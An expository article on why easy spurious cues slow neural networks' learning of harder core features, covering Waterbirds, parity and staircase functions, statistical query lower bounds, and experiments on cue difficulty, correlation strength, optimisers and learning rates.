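# How easy spurious cues slow the learning of harder core features

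## What are core features and spurious cues, and how is their learning measured?

A core feature is the property of the input that determines the correct label, both in training and afterwards. A spurious cue is a property that agrees with the label on most training examples but does not determine it. When a dataset contains both and the cue is easier to learn, a neural network usually learns the cue first. It then takes longer to learn the core feature than it would without the cue. Since 2023, several groups have tried to measure and explain this delay, mostly on small artificial tasks where the experimenter can set exactly how difficult each feature is and how reliable the cue is.

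Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, so the background is an easy cue and the bird is the core feature. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The network was a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, already trained on a large general collection of pictures. After one pass through the training set, it classified 93.8% of test images correctly on average, but only 6.7% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. After 300 passes, average accuracy had risen only slightly, to 97.3%, but accuracy in the worst combination was 60.0%.

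Early work on such failures looked at finished networks. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many of them as shortcuts, which are decision rules that score well on test data resembling the training data but fail on data from elsewhere. One classifier recognised cows on grass but missed them in other surroundings. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The digit alone was enough to determine the label, and the photograph alone was very nearly enough. Their trained networks used only the digit, and randomising the photographs left the outputs essentially unchanged. These results show much less about the course of training than about its outcome. *Complexity Matters*, a workshop paper by Qiu, Kuang and Goel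 (2023), examined the course of training and reported that stronger or simpler cues slow a network's learning of the core feature.

In the digit images, the cue was perfect, so the network could fit every training example using the cue alone. Work on the delay assumes that some training examples contradict the cue, so learning the core feature can lower the network's training error further.

### Margin and the logistic loss

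The networks in this work output a single number h(x) for each input x. The label y is +1 or −1, and the sign of the output is the prediction. The output multiplied by the correct label, y·h(x), is the margin: positive when the network is right, and larger when it is right with more confidence. The logistic loss turns the margin into a penalty,

loss = log(1 + e^(−margin)),

which is 0.69 at margin 0, about 0.05 at margin 3 and about 3.05 at margin −3. (Some papers double it, which only rescales the size of the training steps.)

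Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes how the average loss on a small batch of examples would change with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. How much one example affects the weights depends on its margin through the factor 1/(1 + e^margin), which is 0.5 at margin 0 and about 0.05 at margin 3. Examples that the network already classifies with confidence therefore almost stop contributing to training, whatever the reason for the confidence. Much of the explanation for the delay in learning core features depends on this effect.

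### Functions of ±1 bits

The theory uses functions of bits because there are exact measures of how hard they are to learn, while nobody has an exact measure of how much harder a bird is to learn than a lake. If bits take the values +1 and −1, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits is their product x1x2, which is +1 when the bits are equal and −1 when they differ.

Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of the 2^n possible products of this kind, including the empty product, which is the constant 1. The weight of a product is its correlation with the function, which is the average of the function times the product over all inputs. Two different products have zero correlation with each other, so each weight can be computed without knowing the others. Mathematicians call this sum the Fourier expansion of a Boolean function, and they call the number of bits in a product its degree.

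A parity of degree k is the product of k bits, so its expansion has one term, with weight 1. A learner that has found k − 1 of the k bits predicts the label no better than one that has found none.

A staircase function has a gentler structure. It is the sum x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 and so on, each term adding one bit to the one before. To get a label of +1 or −1 from it, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, the full version of the workshop paper, take the sign of the sum and count zero as +1. They call the result a threshold staircase. At degree 3 it works out as

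½(x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 − x1x3).

Here x1 alone has correlation 0.5 with the label, so it agrees with the label on three inputs out of four. A learner can therefore begin with one bit and improve by adding the next, whereas with a parity it must find all the bits at once. The number of new bits that a learner must find together is called the leap complexity. For odd degrees, the threshold staircase is +1 on half of all inputs. For even degrees, the sum can be zero, and the function is +1 on more than half of all inputs. This is a minor problem because some of the experiments use even degrees.

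### A distribution with a cue and a core feature

Qiu and colleagues divide the input into three separate sets of bits: c core bits, s cue bits and u noise bits. The core feature f_c depends only on the core bits, and the cue f_s depends only on the cue bits. The noise bits affect neither. Usually both functions are parities or both are threshold staircases, with the cue having the lower degree. The label always equals f_c.

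If all inputs were equally likely, the cue would agree with the label half the time. To create a correlation of strength λ, the sampling procedure draws each example at random from one of two sets. With probability λ, it draws from the inputs on which f_c and f_s agree, and otherwise from those on which they disagree. The agreeing examples form the majority group and the disagreeing ones the minority group. At λ = 0.5 the cue carries no information about the label, and at λ = 1 it always matches it.

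This leaves the core bits and the cue bits each uniformly distributed, provided that both functions are balanced between +1 and −1. Only their joint distribution is skewed. In real data, the core feature and the cue are rarely this easy to separate. Qiu and colleagues point out that in sentence-pair datasets, where a negation word often serves as the cue, removing that word changes the meaning of the sentence, so the cue and the core feature share the same words.

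A second description of the same data is more useful in calculations. Uniform data are half agreeing and half disagreeing examples. One can therefore pair off all the disagreeing examples, a share of 1 − λ, with an equal share of agreeing ones, and the pairs together make up uniform data. Only agreeing examples are left over:

skewed data = 2(1 − λ) × uniform data + (2λ − 1) × agreeing data.

At λ = 0.9, training is equivalent to drawing 80% of the examples from data where the cue always matches the label and 20% from data where the two are uncorrelated.

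The correlation of the label with any product of bits follows directly. For two parities there are just three cases:

- The core product has correlation 1 with the label.
- The cue product has correlation 2λ − 1, since it is right on a share λ of the examples and wrong on 1 − λ.
- Every other product has correlation 0, including the product of all core and cue bits together.

For other functions, Qiu and colleagues' general rule is that a product's correlation with the label equals its weight in the core feature plus (2λ − 1) times its weight in the cue. In both cases, the core feature predicts the label better than the cue at every λ below 1. A learner that could try every product and keep the best would choose the core feature, and the cue would not hinder learning. The cue's head start must therefore come from how gradient descent searches, not from its predictive power.

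The smallest interesting example has a core of two bits, x1x2, and a cue of one bit, x3. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse this case with additional noise bits. (They write λ for the share of the minority, so their 0.1 is the 0.9 of Qiu and colleagues, and they flip the sign of the label, which changes nothing of substance.) Without the noise bits there are eight possible inputs. At λ = 0.9 their probabilities are:

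| x1 | x2 | Label x1x2 | Probability with x3 = +1 | Probability with x3 = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.225 | 0.025 |

Each of the four majority inputs has probability 0.225, and each of the four minority inputs has probability 0.025. A classifier that outputs x3 is right on 90% of the training data. It is right on all of the majority inputs and none of the minority inputs, so its accuracy on balanced data is 50%, which is chance. x1 and x2 are each right on 50% of the training data. Combining either one with x3 doesn't help, since a classifier that uses only x1 and x3 can still predict the label only 90% of the time.

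A network can also remove more than half of the loss without using x1 or x2. If it outputs 2·x3, its margin is +2 on the majority and −2 on the minority, and its average loss is 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a network that outputs zero.

### Measures of learning

Training accuracy is a poor measure of core-feature learning, because a network can reach 90% by learning the cue perfectly and the core feature not at all. Qiu and colleagues therefore test the network on uniform inputs, where cue and core feature are independent. Core correlation is the average, over these inputs, of f_c times the sign of the network's output. Spurious correlation is the same average with f_s in place of f_c. A network that follows only the cue has core correlation 0 and spurious correlation 1, and these values are reversed for a network that follows only the core feature.

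Qiu and colleagues equate core correlation with accuracy averaged over the groups, but with labels of ±1 it is twice that accuracy minus one. Their usual threshold for a learned core feature, a core correlation of 0.95, therefore corresponds to 97.5% accuracy. The core and spurious correlations can never add up to more than 1, because the cue and the core feature disagree on half of all balanced inputs, where the prediction can match only one of them. Spurious correlation thus has to fall as core correlation climbs towards 1, so its fall is not evidence that the network has lost the cue.

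Decoded correlation measures what the network's hidden layer represents, whether or not the output uses it. At the end of each epoch, Qiu and colleagues keep the hidden layer fixed and replace the last layer with a new one fitted by logistic regression on balanced data, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the cue. They use up to 2,000 balanced examples for the fit and up to 2,000 others for the test. Because the two fits are separate, both decoded correlations can be high at once.

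In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) give an example of what decoded correlation adds to test accuracy. They trained a three-layer network on 50-bit inputs with a staircase core of degree 8, a one-bit cue and λ = 0.9. With SGD, the network reached 89.6% test accuracy, about what the cue alone would score on data as skewed as the training set. Its decoded core correlation was 0.51, against 0.78 for the cue, so the hidden layer held part of the core feature, which could not be inferred from accuracy alone. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight separately, accuracy was 97.9%, decoded core correlation was 0.87 and decoded cue correlation was 0.36.

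Decoded correlations need a baseline. Qiu and colleagues remark that image networks pretrained on other images often show very high decoded core correlation before they have learned anything from the skewed data. A one-bit cue probably raises the same problem in a milder form, since even a random hidden layer, if it is wide enough, lets a new last layer recover a single input bit fairly well. The change in decoded correlation during training is therefore more informative than its level. For the two-bit example, LaBonte and Muthukumar use a more direct method. They track how much of each hidden neuron's weight vector points along the cue bit and how much points along the directions that matter for x1x2.

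The last choice is whether to train on new examples throughout or reuse a fixed sample. In the online setting, every batch contains new examples, so the network has nothing to memorise, and a delay in training steps also means that it needs more examples. An "epoch" in this setting is just a set number of new examples, 10,000 in the default set-up of Qiu and colleagues. In the finite-data setting, the network trains repeatedly on a fixed sample, which has 20,000 to 60,000 examples in their Boolean experiments. With 20,000 examples and λ = 0.9, about 2,000 are minority examples, and the network can lower its loss by memorising them individually. If it does so before learning the core feature, little loss remains to drive learning of that feature, and a delay that would have been temporary online can become permanent.

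Something like this seems to have happened in one experiment by Shah and colleagues. Their small networks could use either a simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy or several harder ones that allowed 100%. The networks scored at least 98% on the training data and about 95% on test data, and they did not use the harder features at all. The Waterbirds network also classified every training image correctly by the end, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it still misclassified 40% of test images in its worst group. Its earlier training had also helped it, since according to Qiu and colleagues, networks that start on Waterbirds from random weights do not learn the core feature at all.

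## Why is a high-degree feature slow to learn even without a cue?

A network takes a long time to learn a high-degree parity even when the data contain no cue, and any delay from a cue adds to that time. The slow part is finding the right set of bits, because gradient descent gets very little guidance in this search, even though relatively few examples contain enough information to identify the set. Suppose there are 20 input bits, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. There are 4,845 possible sets when k is 4, and 184,756 when k is 10. (Qiu and colleagues use a cue of degree 4 and a core feature of degree 10 in several of their experiments.) On a random example, the product of a wrong set matches the label half the time, so each new example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 28 examples, the chance that any wrong set of 10 bits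 still fits every label is below one in a thousand.

### Why a parity gives no partial credit

Suppose the label is the product x1x2x3x4 and a learner has found x1, x2 and x3. Whatever values those three bits take, x4 is still +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the label is too. Any function that ignores a relevant bit therefore has zero correlation with the label. Without that bit, the best a network can do is output 0 everywhere, which leaves the logistic loss at 0.69.

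Wrong guesses are also all equally wrong, because two different parities always have zero correlation. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a learner that guesses a set of bits and checks its accuracy therefore can't tell from a wrong guess which of its bits are right, or how many. A guess with three of the four right bits scores 50%, the same as a guess with none.

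### The statistical query bound

To prove that the search must be long, we have to specify what the learner may do. The usual choice is the statistical query model of Michael Kearns, who proved in a 1998 paper that some parities take exponentially many queries to learn. In this model, the learner chooses a function q of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and asks for the average of q over the data, but never sees individual examples. An oracle answers with any number within a tolerance τ of the true average.

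Gradient descent fits this description fairly well because each entry of the population gradient is the average of some function of the input and the label. Estimating an average to within τ takes roughly 1/τ² examples, so a small tolerance requires a large batch.

The proof that parities need many queries is short:

1. The label y is +1 or −1, so any query can take the form q(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x), where a and b depend only on the input and b also stays between −1 and 1.
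2. The average of a(x) is the same whichever parity produces the labels. Only the average of y·b(x) depends on the parity, and it equals the weight of that parity in the Fourier expansion of b.
3. The squares of all the weights in an expansion add up to the average of b², which is at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a weight larger than τ.
4. For every other parity, the average of a(x) is a valid answer. The oracle can give that answer each time, and the learner then cannot distinguish between these parities.

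Each query thus rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. If C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n, finding the right set takes about

C(n,k) × τ²

queries. In 1994, Blum, Furst and colleagues, in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*, turned this argument into a general measure. The number of nearly uncorrelated functions in a class determines how many queries a learner needs to do even slightly better than guessing. Parities are an extreme case because all of them are exactly uncorrelated.

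With 20 bits and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is 49 queries at degree 4 and 1,848 at degree 10. With a tolerance of 0.01, it falls to 19 queries at degree 10 and to less than one at degree 4, where it no longer constrains the learner. A learner can use fewer queries if the answers are more precise, so the bound effectively limits the number of queries multiplied by the number of examples used to answer each one. This limit is weak for small inputs but becomes severe as n grows, because C(n,k) grows like n^k when k is fixed.

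### How little the gradient depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, apply the same counting directly to gradients. They fix the network's weights w, draw the target function at random from a set H of uncorrelated functions, and calculate how much the population gradient varies from one target to another. Their result is

variance of the gradient ≤ G(w)² / |H|,

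where |H| is the number of possible targets. G(w)² is an upper limit on the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, so it measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in them.

With the squared loss, the target affects the gradient only through its correlation with the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. The squared correlations of any one function with all the targets in H add up to at most the function's average square, so their average over the |H| targets is at most 1/|H| of that average square. With 20 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical size of at most 1/70 of G(w) at degree 4 and 1/430 at degree 10. This bound holds for every architecture, so adding layers or neurons does not remove the problem.

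Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer, ten times as wide as the input, on parities of randomly chosen bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the number of input bits grew. At around 30 bits, they saw no progress beyond chance in a reasonable time. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have the same difficulty. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained a three-layer network and a small Transformer on parities of about half the input bits. The three-layer network did worse as the parities grew. The Transformer handled wrong labels better but had more trouble with large parities, even with plenty of data. The comparison between the two is only rough, because the Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

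The variance bound applies to one fixed setting of the weights, and a small variance does not by itself make learning impossible. Abbe and Sandon (2020) object in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. To prove failure over a whole training run, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues need an oracle that returns each gradient with a small, arbitrary error, which may be far below machine precision. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) extends the argument to gradients computed on a finite sample, but it also uses an approximate oracle, which returns the average gradient over all targets whenever the true gradient is close enough to that average. The trained network therefore ends up the same for nearly every target.

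### The signal at initialisation

The bounds limit how much a gradient can depend on the target. Barak and colleagues calculate the actual dependence for one kind of starting point. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds a small constant to a weighted sum of the input bits and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. All the weights in this layer start at +1 or −1. The neurons start in pairs that cancel each other, so the network initially outputs 0 on every input. Every example therefore has margin 0 and counts equally in the gradient.

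Consider a neuron whose weights are all +1, and let the number of bits n be odd. The neuron is active when more than half of the bits are +1, which is when the majority function of the bits equals +1. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient on the weight of bit x_j is the average of

label × x_j × (1 if the neuron is active, 0 if not).

The label is the product of the k relevant bits. Multiplying it by x_j leaves a product of k − 1 bits if x_j is relevant, because x_j² = 1, and gives a product of k + 1 bits if x_j is irrelevant. The gradient is therefore half the weight of a (k − 1)-bit product in the Fourier expansion of the majority function for a relevant bit, and half the weight of a (k + 1)-bit product for an irrelevant one. The difference between these weights is the Fourier gap. If the gap were zero, the gradient at the first step would be the same for relevant and irrelevant bits.

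For odd m, the weight of an m-bit product in the majority of n bits has the size

[C((n−1)/2, (m−1)/2) / C(n−1, m−1)] × [C(n−1, (n−1)/2) / 2^(n−1)].

The weight is positive for m = 1, 5, 9 and so on, and negative for m = 3, 7, 11 and so on. It is zero for even m, so the calculation is useful only for parities of even degree. The second bracket does not depend on m (it is 0.176 for n = 21), and leaving it out makes the numbers easier to compare. Without it, at degree 4, a relevant bit gets −C(10,1)/C(20,2) = −10/190, and an irrelevant bit gets C(10,2)/C(20,4) = 45/4,845.

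| Degree of the parity | Weight for a relevant bit | Weight for an irrelevant bit | Gap with signs | Gap in size only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0000 | −0.0526 | 1.0526 | 0.9474 |
| 4 | −0.0526 | 0.0093 | 0.0619 | 0.0433 |
| 6 | 0.0093 | −0.0031 | 0.0124 | 0.0062 |
| 8 | −0.0031 | 0.0017 | 0.0048 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 0.0017 | −0.0014 | 0.0030 | 0.0003 |

Qiu and colleagues define the gap with signs, which gives 0.062 at degree 4 and 0.0030 at degree 10, a ratio of about 20. The signs matter because training pushes the weights on relevant and irrelevant bits in opposite directions. In half of the neurons, the first step increases the weights on relevant bits and decreases those on irrelevant bits. The same is true of neurons whose weights start as a mixture of +1 and −1, if we measure each change relative to the weight's sign.

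Barak and colleagues compare only the sizes of the two weights. Their version of the gap falls by a factor of about 143 between degree 4 and degree 10. It is nearly zero at degree 10 because products of k − 1 and k + 1 bits have nearly equal weights when k is close to half of 21.

Whichever definition one uses, the network has to detect the gap against sampling noise. On a single example, the quantity in the average above is 0 when the neuron is inactive, which is half the time, and otherwise +1 or −1. With the factor of 0.176 put back, the signed gap in the gradient is 0.0055 at degree 4 and 0.00027 at degree 10. To keep the noise in one weight's gradient from exceeding this gap, the batch must contain about 17,000 examples at degree 4 and about 7 million at degree 10. These figures show how steeply the signal weakens with degree, but they don't predict training time because they are for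 one neuron and one step. A real network has many neurons and adds up small updates over many steps, and Barak and colleagues observed that the gap tends to grow during training.

As the degree rises, the signal weakens faster than the number of candidate sets grows. With 21 bits, there are 59 times as many sets of 10 bits as sets of 4, but the number of examples needed to detect the gap rises by a factor of more than 400. An actual network can therefore do considerably worse than the lower bounds. For a fixed degree k and a growing number of bits n, the gap shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed to find the relevant bits from the first gradient grows roughly like n^(k−1). In training experiments, Barak and colleagues found that networks learn small parities in a number of steps that also grows like a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k.

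### What the lower bounds do not rule out

Parity is easy to learn for an algorithm that can use individual examples. Writing +1 as 0 and −1 as 1 turns a product of bits into a sum that is either even or odd, so each example gives a linear equation for the unknown set of bits. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the set from little more than n examples, whatever the degree. It is not a statistical query algorithm, because it uses the exact label of each example rather than averages over many examples.

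The gradient on a single example is not a statistical query. Earlier theoretical work cited by Barak and colleagues showed that stochastic gradient descent can learn any parity if the network and its starting weights are designed so that training carries out Gaussian elimination. Ordinary networks aren't built this way, but the result means that how hard parity is to learn by gradient training depends on the network and on how precisely training can use its gradients.

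Wrong labels make elimination useless, since one false equation can make the solution wrong. Barak and colleagues report a widespread belief that, if even a small share of the labels is wrong, no algorithm can find the k bits in fewer than about n^(ck) steps, for some constant c. Several cryptographic schemes depend on this belief, but it is unproven, and a new algorithm could overturn it. The statistical query bounds are proved without assuming that any other problem is hard, so they do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* in October 2026 that an OpenAI system had refuted that conjecture that month with a machine-checked proof. Research on neural networks in 2026 still uses parity as a standard hard problem, including in Paren's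 experiments with wrong labels.

The bounds are also limited to the worst case, showing that every algorithm fails on some parity but not that any particular parity is hard. For example, a program that always outputs x1x2x3x4 learns that parity perfectly. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove a result for each fixed parity. They study ReLU networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed starting weights, trained by gradient descent with random noise added at every step. In this setting, the number of steps needed to make any noticeable progress grows exponentially with the parity's degree.

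Shoshani and Shamir's proof depends on the starting weights. If these are +1 and −1, the relevant quantity is a Fourier weight of the ordinary majority function, which is not always small. With 21 bits, for example, a parity of degree 20 has exactly the same signed gap as a parity of degree 2. If the starting weights are normally distributed, the neuron takes a weighted majority instead. Shoshani and Shamir show that for a parity of degree k, the square of the corresponding Fourier weight is on average below 6·e^(−k/4), so it shrinks exponentially with the degree. This bound holds even for the parity of all the bits.

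This explains failures at very high degrees but not at the degrees used in the experiments on cues. At degree 10 the limit is 0.49, which adds nothing because the squared weight cannot exceed 0.25 anyway. The theorem about training also requires a degree of at least 72 times a logarithm that grows with network size and training length. For parities of degree 4 or 10, the exact calculation with the majority function is more informative.

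Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, show that gradient training can come close to the lower bound. They use sign SGD, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it finds the parity with about n^(k−1) examples, compared with about n^(k+1) in the corresponding theorem of Barak and colleagues. Each example provides one number for each weight of each neuron, so the total is about n^k queries, which matches the bound.

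The method needs favourable conditions. The neurons compute the k-th power of their weighted sum instead of a ReLU, so the designer must know the degree in advance. The derivative of a k-th power contains no products of more than k − 1 bits, so the population gradient on every irrelevant bit is exactly zero. The algorithm ignores gradients below a threshold, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, then removes the irrelevant bits. Each batch must contain about n^(k−1) examples, because with fewer the noise would hide the signal. The network needs only a few steps, but the number of examples still grows steeply with the degree. Kou and colleagues note that sign SGD behaves much like Adam when the steps are small. Their result may therefore have some bearing on why Adam learned more of the core feature than SGD in Vasudeva and colleagues' experiment, though that experiment used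 a staircase and an ordinary network.

A wider network can compensate for less precise gradients, up to a point. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) study this tradeoff using effective width, the number of different functions the hidden neurons compute, so a thousand copies of one neuron count as one. For a parity of fixed degree k, they find that the effective width multiplied by the number of examples must reach about n^(k−1). One way to use extra width is to let each neuron read only a small group of bits. Neurons whose group contains the right bits then get a stronger signal, but covering all the possible groups takes many neurons. Once the network has found the parity, a number of neurons proportional to k is enough to represent it, so finding a parity can require a much larger network than storing it.

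All of these results assume that the input bits are independent and uniformly distributed. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2022) shows that learning can be much easier without this assumption. In its data, the label can be a parity of several hidden patterns, but each relevant pattern is also correlated with the label by itself. Gradient descent learns this task efficiently because learning any one of these patterns already reduces the loss. When the patterns are uniformly distributed, no polynomial-time statistical query algorithm does even slightly better than guessing. The kind of cue that Qiu and colleagues add does not help the core feature in this way, because it does not make any product of only some of the core bits correlate with the label.

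## How much does an easy cue delay the core feature in experiments?

Qiu and colleagues measured how much a cue lengthens this search by training the same small network many times and varying only the cue. The network has one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons. They trained it using SGD on batches of 64 fresh examples, so an epoch of 10,000 examples took about 156 steps. For each run, they recorded the number of epochs until core correlation reached 0.95. The baseline was training at λ = 0.5, where the cue bits are present but uninformative. They compared cues of different degree once with parities and once with threshold staircases, repeating each setting 30 times.

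The input in the parity comparisons always has 20 bits, so a cue of higher degree replaces some of the noise bits instead of making the input longer. This is sensible, since a longer input would by itself make the core parity harder to find.

### Easier and harder cues

Correlated cues lengthened the time needed to learn the core feature, and easier cues generally lengthened it more. However, Qiu and colleagues describe the relation as an arch (a "concave U"). Training time is low at degree zero (the baseline), rises to a peak, then falls as the cue approaches the core feature in difficulty. Simpler cues therefore cause longer delays only on the falling side of the arch.

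Even when the cue was nearly as hard to learn as the core feature, the network took substantially longer to learn the core feature than it did without a cue. Outside the laboratory, cues can therefore cause trouble even when they are harder to learn than a coloured background.

The parity results are noisier than the staircase results. When the cue's degree and λ are both high, repeated parity runs differ so widely that an average over 30 runs describes none of them very well. Repeated staircase runs are much alike and show the extra delay from simpler cues more clearly, so they are better evidence that the cue's complexity matters. Qiu and colleagues saw the same behaviour in deeper networks.

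### Weaker and stronger correlations

Strengthening the correlation hardly changes the time needed to learn the core feature until λ reaches about 0.8, where the cue is right four times out of five. Beyond that, the learning time rises steeply.

With an unlimited supply of fresh data, the cue only delays learning of the core feature. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually learns it perfectly, although just one example in a hundred contradicts the cue and so more than half of all batches of 64 contain no such example.

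Some of the delay comes late in training. With parities, core correlation stays near zero for a long time and then rises suddenly. When λ is above 0.9, the network also converges much more slowly after the rise begins. The number of epochs needed to reach a core correlation of 0.95 therefore includes both the time spent finding the core bits and the time spent aligning the output with them.

### Limited data and images

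When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 20,000 parity examples, the delay became permanent in many runs. Core correlation settled at a low value, and the final result depended heavily on the random starting weights. With 40,000 examples, a λ above 0.9 still seriously impaired learning of the core feature.

They also built two datasets with deliberately difficult cues. The first has 60,000 examples, with a staircase of degree 14 as the core feature and a staircase of degree 10 as the cue, at λ = 0.9. The second consists of paired images, often called dominoes because one picture sits above the other. Its core feature is whether one picture shows a cat or a dog, and its cue is whether the other shows a truck or a car, at λ = 0.95. The table gives the final core correlation, with the corresponding accuracy on balanced data in brackets.

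| Data | Cue uncorrelated with label | Cue correlated with label | Correlated, last layer refitted on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircases | 0.76 (88%) | 0.56 (78%) | 0.62 (81%) |
| Paired images | 0.70 (85%) | 0.375 (69%) | 0.55 (78%) |

Neither network reached 0.95 even without a correlated cue, so there was too little data to begin with, and the cue made the shortage worse. Refitting the last layer recovered less than a third of the loss on the staircases and about half of it on the images. Much of the damage was therefore in the hidden layers, which had learned a poorer version of the core feature, and only part of it came from the output layer giving the cue too much weight.

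The domino experiments give the same ordering as the staircases. Qiu and colleagues kept trucks and cars as the core feature, set λ to 0.95 and used three cues of increasing difficulty: handwritten zeros and ones, handwritten sevens and nines, and pictures of dresses and coats. The harder the cue, the less it reduced the network's final performance. The difficulty ranking is plausible, but it rests on convention rather than an exact measure. Only 10,000 images of trucks and cars were available, and core correlation stayed well below 0.9. The results therefore support the claim that easier cues do more harm, but they can't show whether a network with more data would have caught up.

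However, when Qiu and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, neither cue difficulty nor correlation strength made much difference on the domino images, and spurious correlation stayed low throughout training. Pretraining had probably already done most of the search for features, so there was little learning left to delay. Pretraining does not fully protect against spurious cues, though, as the Waterbirds errors described earlier show.

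### The choice of optimiser

The Boolean runs above used one default learning rate and SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, so some of the delay may come from the training method rather than the data. In an experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues with a staircase of degree 8 and a one-bit cue, Adam learned much more of the core feature than SGD did. The network had only 20 neurons per hidden layer and trained for 80,000 epochs on the same 10,000 examples, about 1,000 of which contradicted the cue. Vasudeva and colleagues gave each optimiser the best of several learning rates and compared the networks at similar training loss, so the result shows which feature a network uses at a given fit to the data, but not how many steps Adam saves.

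The difference may come from how SGD and Adam scale their steps. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so weights with small gradients hardly move. Adam divides each step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so a weight with a small but steady gradient can move about as fast as one with a large gradient. The gradient on the bits of a complex core feature is much smaller than the gradient on an easy cue, so this rescaling should help the model learn the core feature.

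Vasudeva and colleagues prove a similar result for a simpler problem. Their data have two informative coordinates. The first separates the classes fairly well on its own, and a classifier that also uses the second does slightly better. Under gradient descent, every neuron aligns with the first coordinate, and the boundary between the classes is a straight line. Under sign descent, which is Adam without its running averages, about half of the neurons use both coordinates, and the boundary bends. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified loss, and the accuracy gain in simulations was well under one percentage point. The data also contain no cue that a minority of examples contradicts. I would use the theorem only to support the general idea that equal step sizes help weak features.

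Results on more realistic data are mixed. The table shows worst-group accuracy, again from Vasudeva and colleagues. In the domino dataset, the core feature is a truck or a car, and the cue is a handwritten zero or one.

| Dataset | Core feature and cue | Starting weights | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes, λ = 0.95 | vehicle; digit | random | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Waterbirds | bird; background | pretrained | 72.0% | 73.4% |
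| CelebA | hair colour; gender | pretrained | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI | relation between two sentences; negation words | pretrained | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments | toxicity of a comment; mention of a demographic group | pretrained | 43.7% | 69.6% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The gains are large on the two language datasets, but on CivilComments Adam also raised average accuracy from 73.0% to 83.7%. SGD may have trained that language model badly, in which case the gain has little to do with cues.

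The domino result is the closest to the Boolean experiments because the network started from random weights. Adam did better than SGD there, but its network was still far from using the core feature reliably. After Vasudeva and colleagues refitted the last layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam, so both networks had already learned a good deal about the vehicles, though it barely affected their outputs. With a cue that matched 99% of the labels, worst-group accuracy before refitting was only 0.2% even with Adam.

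### The learning rate

Larger learning rates also seem to help. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained a fully connected network on the parity data of Qiu and colleagues at λ = 0.9, using 10,000 examples and a constant learning rate. They stopped training when the network classified every training example correctly. The network did better on balanced test data as the learning rate increased, until the rate was so large that training broke down.

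All of these networks eventually fit the minority examples, either by learning the core feature or by keeping the cue and memorising the exceptions. Barsbey and colleagues conclude that small learning rates allow the network to memorise, while large ones steer it away from the cue.

The proposed mechanism begins while the network follows only the cue. Large steps quickly make its outputs larger, so it becomes very confident, even on the minority examples it gets wrong. Suppose λ is 0.9. If the outputs are +2 and −2, the majority contributes slightly more to the weight updates than the minority, because it has nine times as many examples. If the outputs grow to +4 and −4, each majority example contributes very little, and the minority's total contribution is about six times the majority's. The updates then work strongly against the cue. Barsbey and colleagues compare this to repeatedly resetting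 the part of the network that uses it.

Their main evidence is a correlation. Across training runs with different learning rates, networks did better on balanced data if minority examples had at some point made up a larger share of the loss. The mechanism predicts this, but a large learning rate also changes many other things, which could explain the correlation instead.

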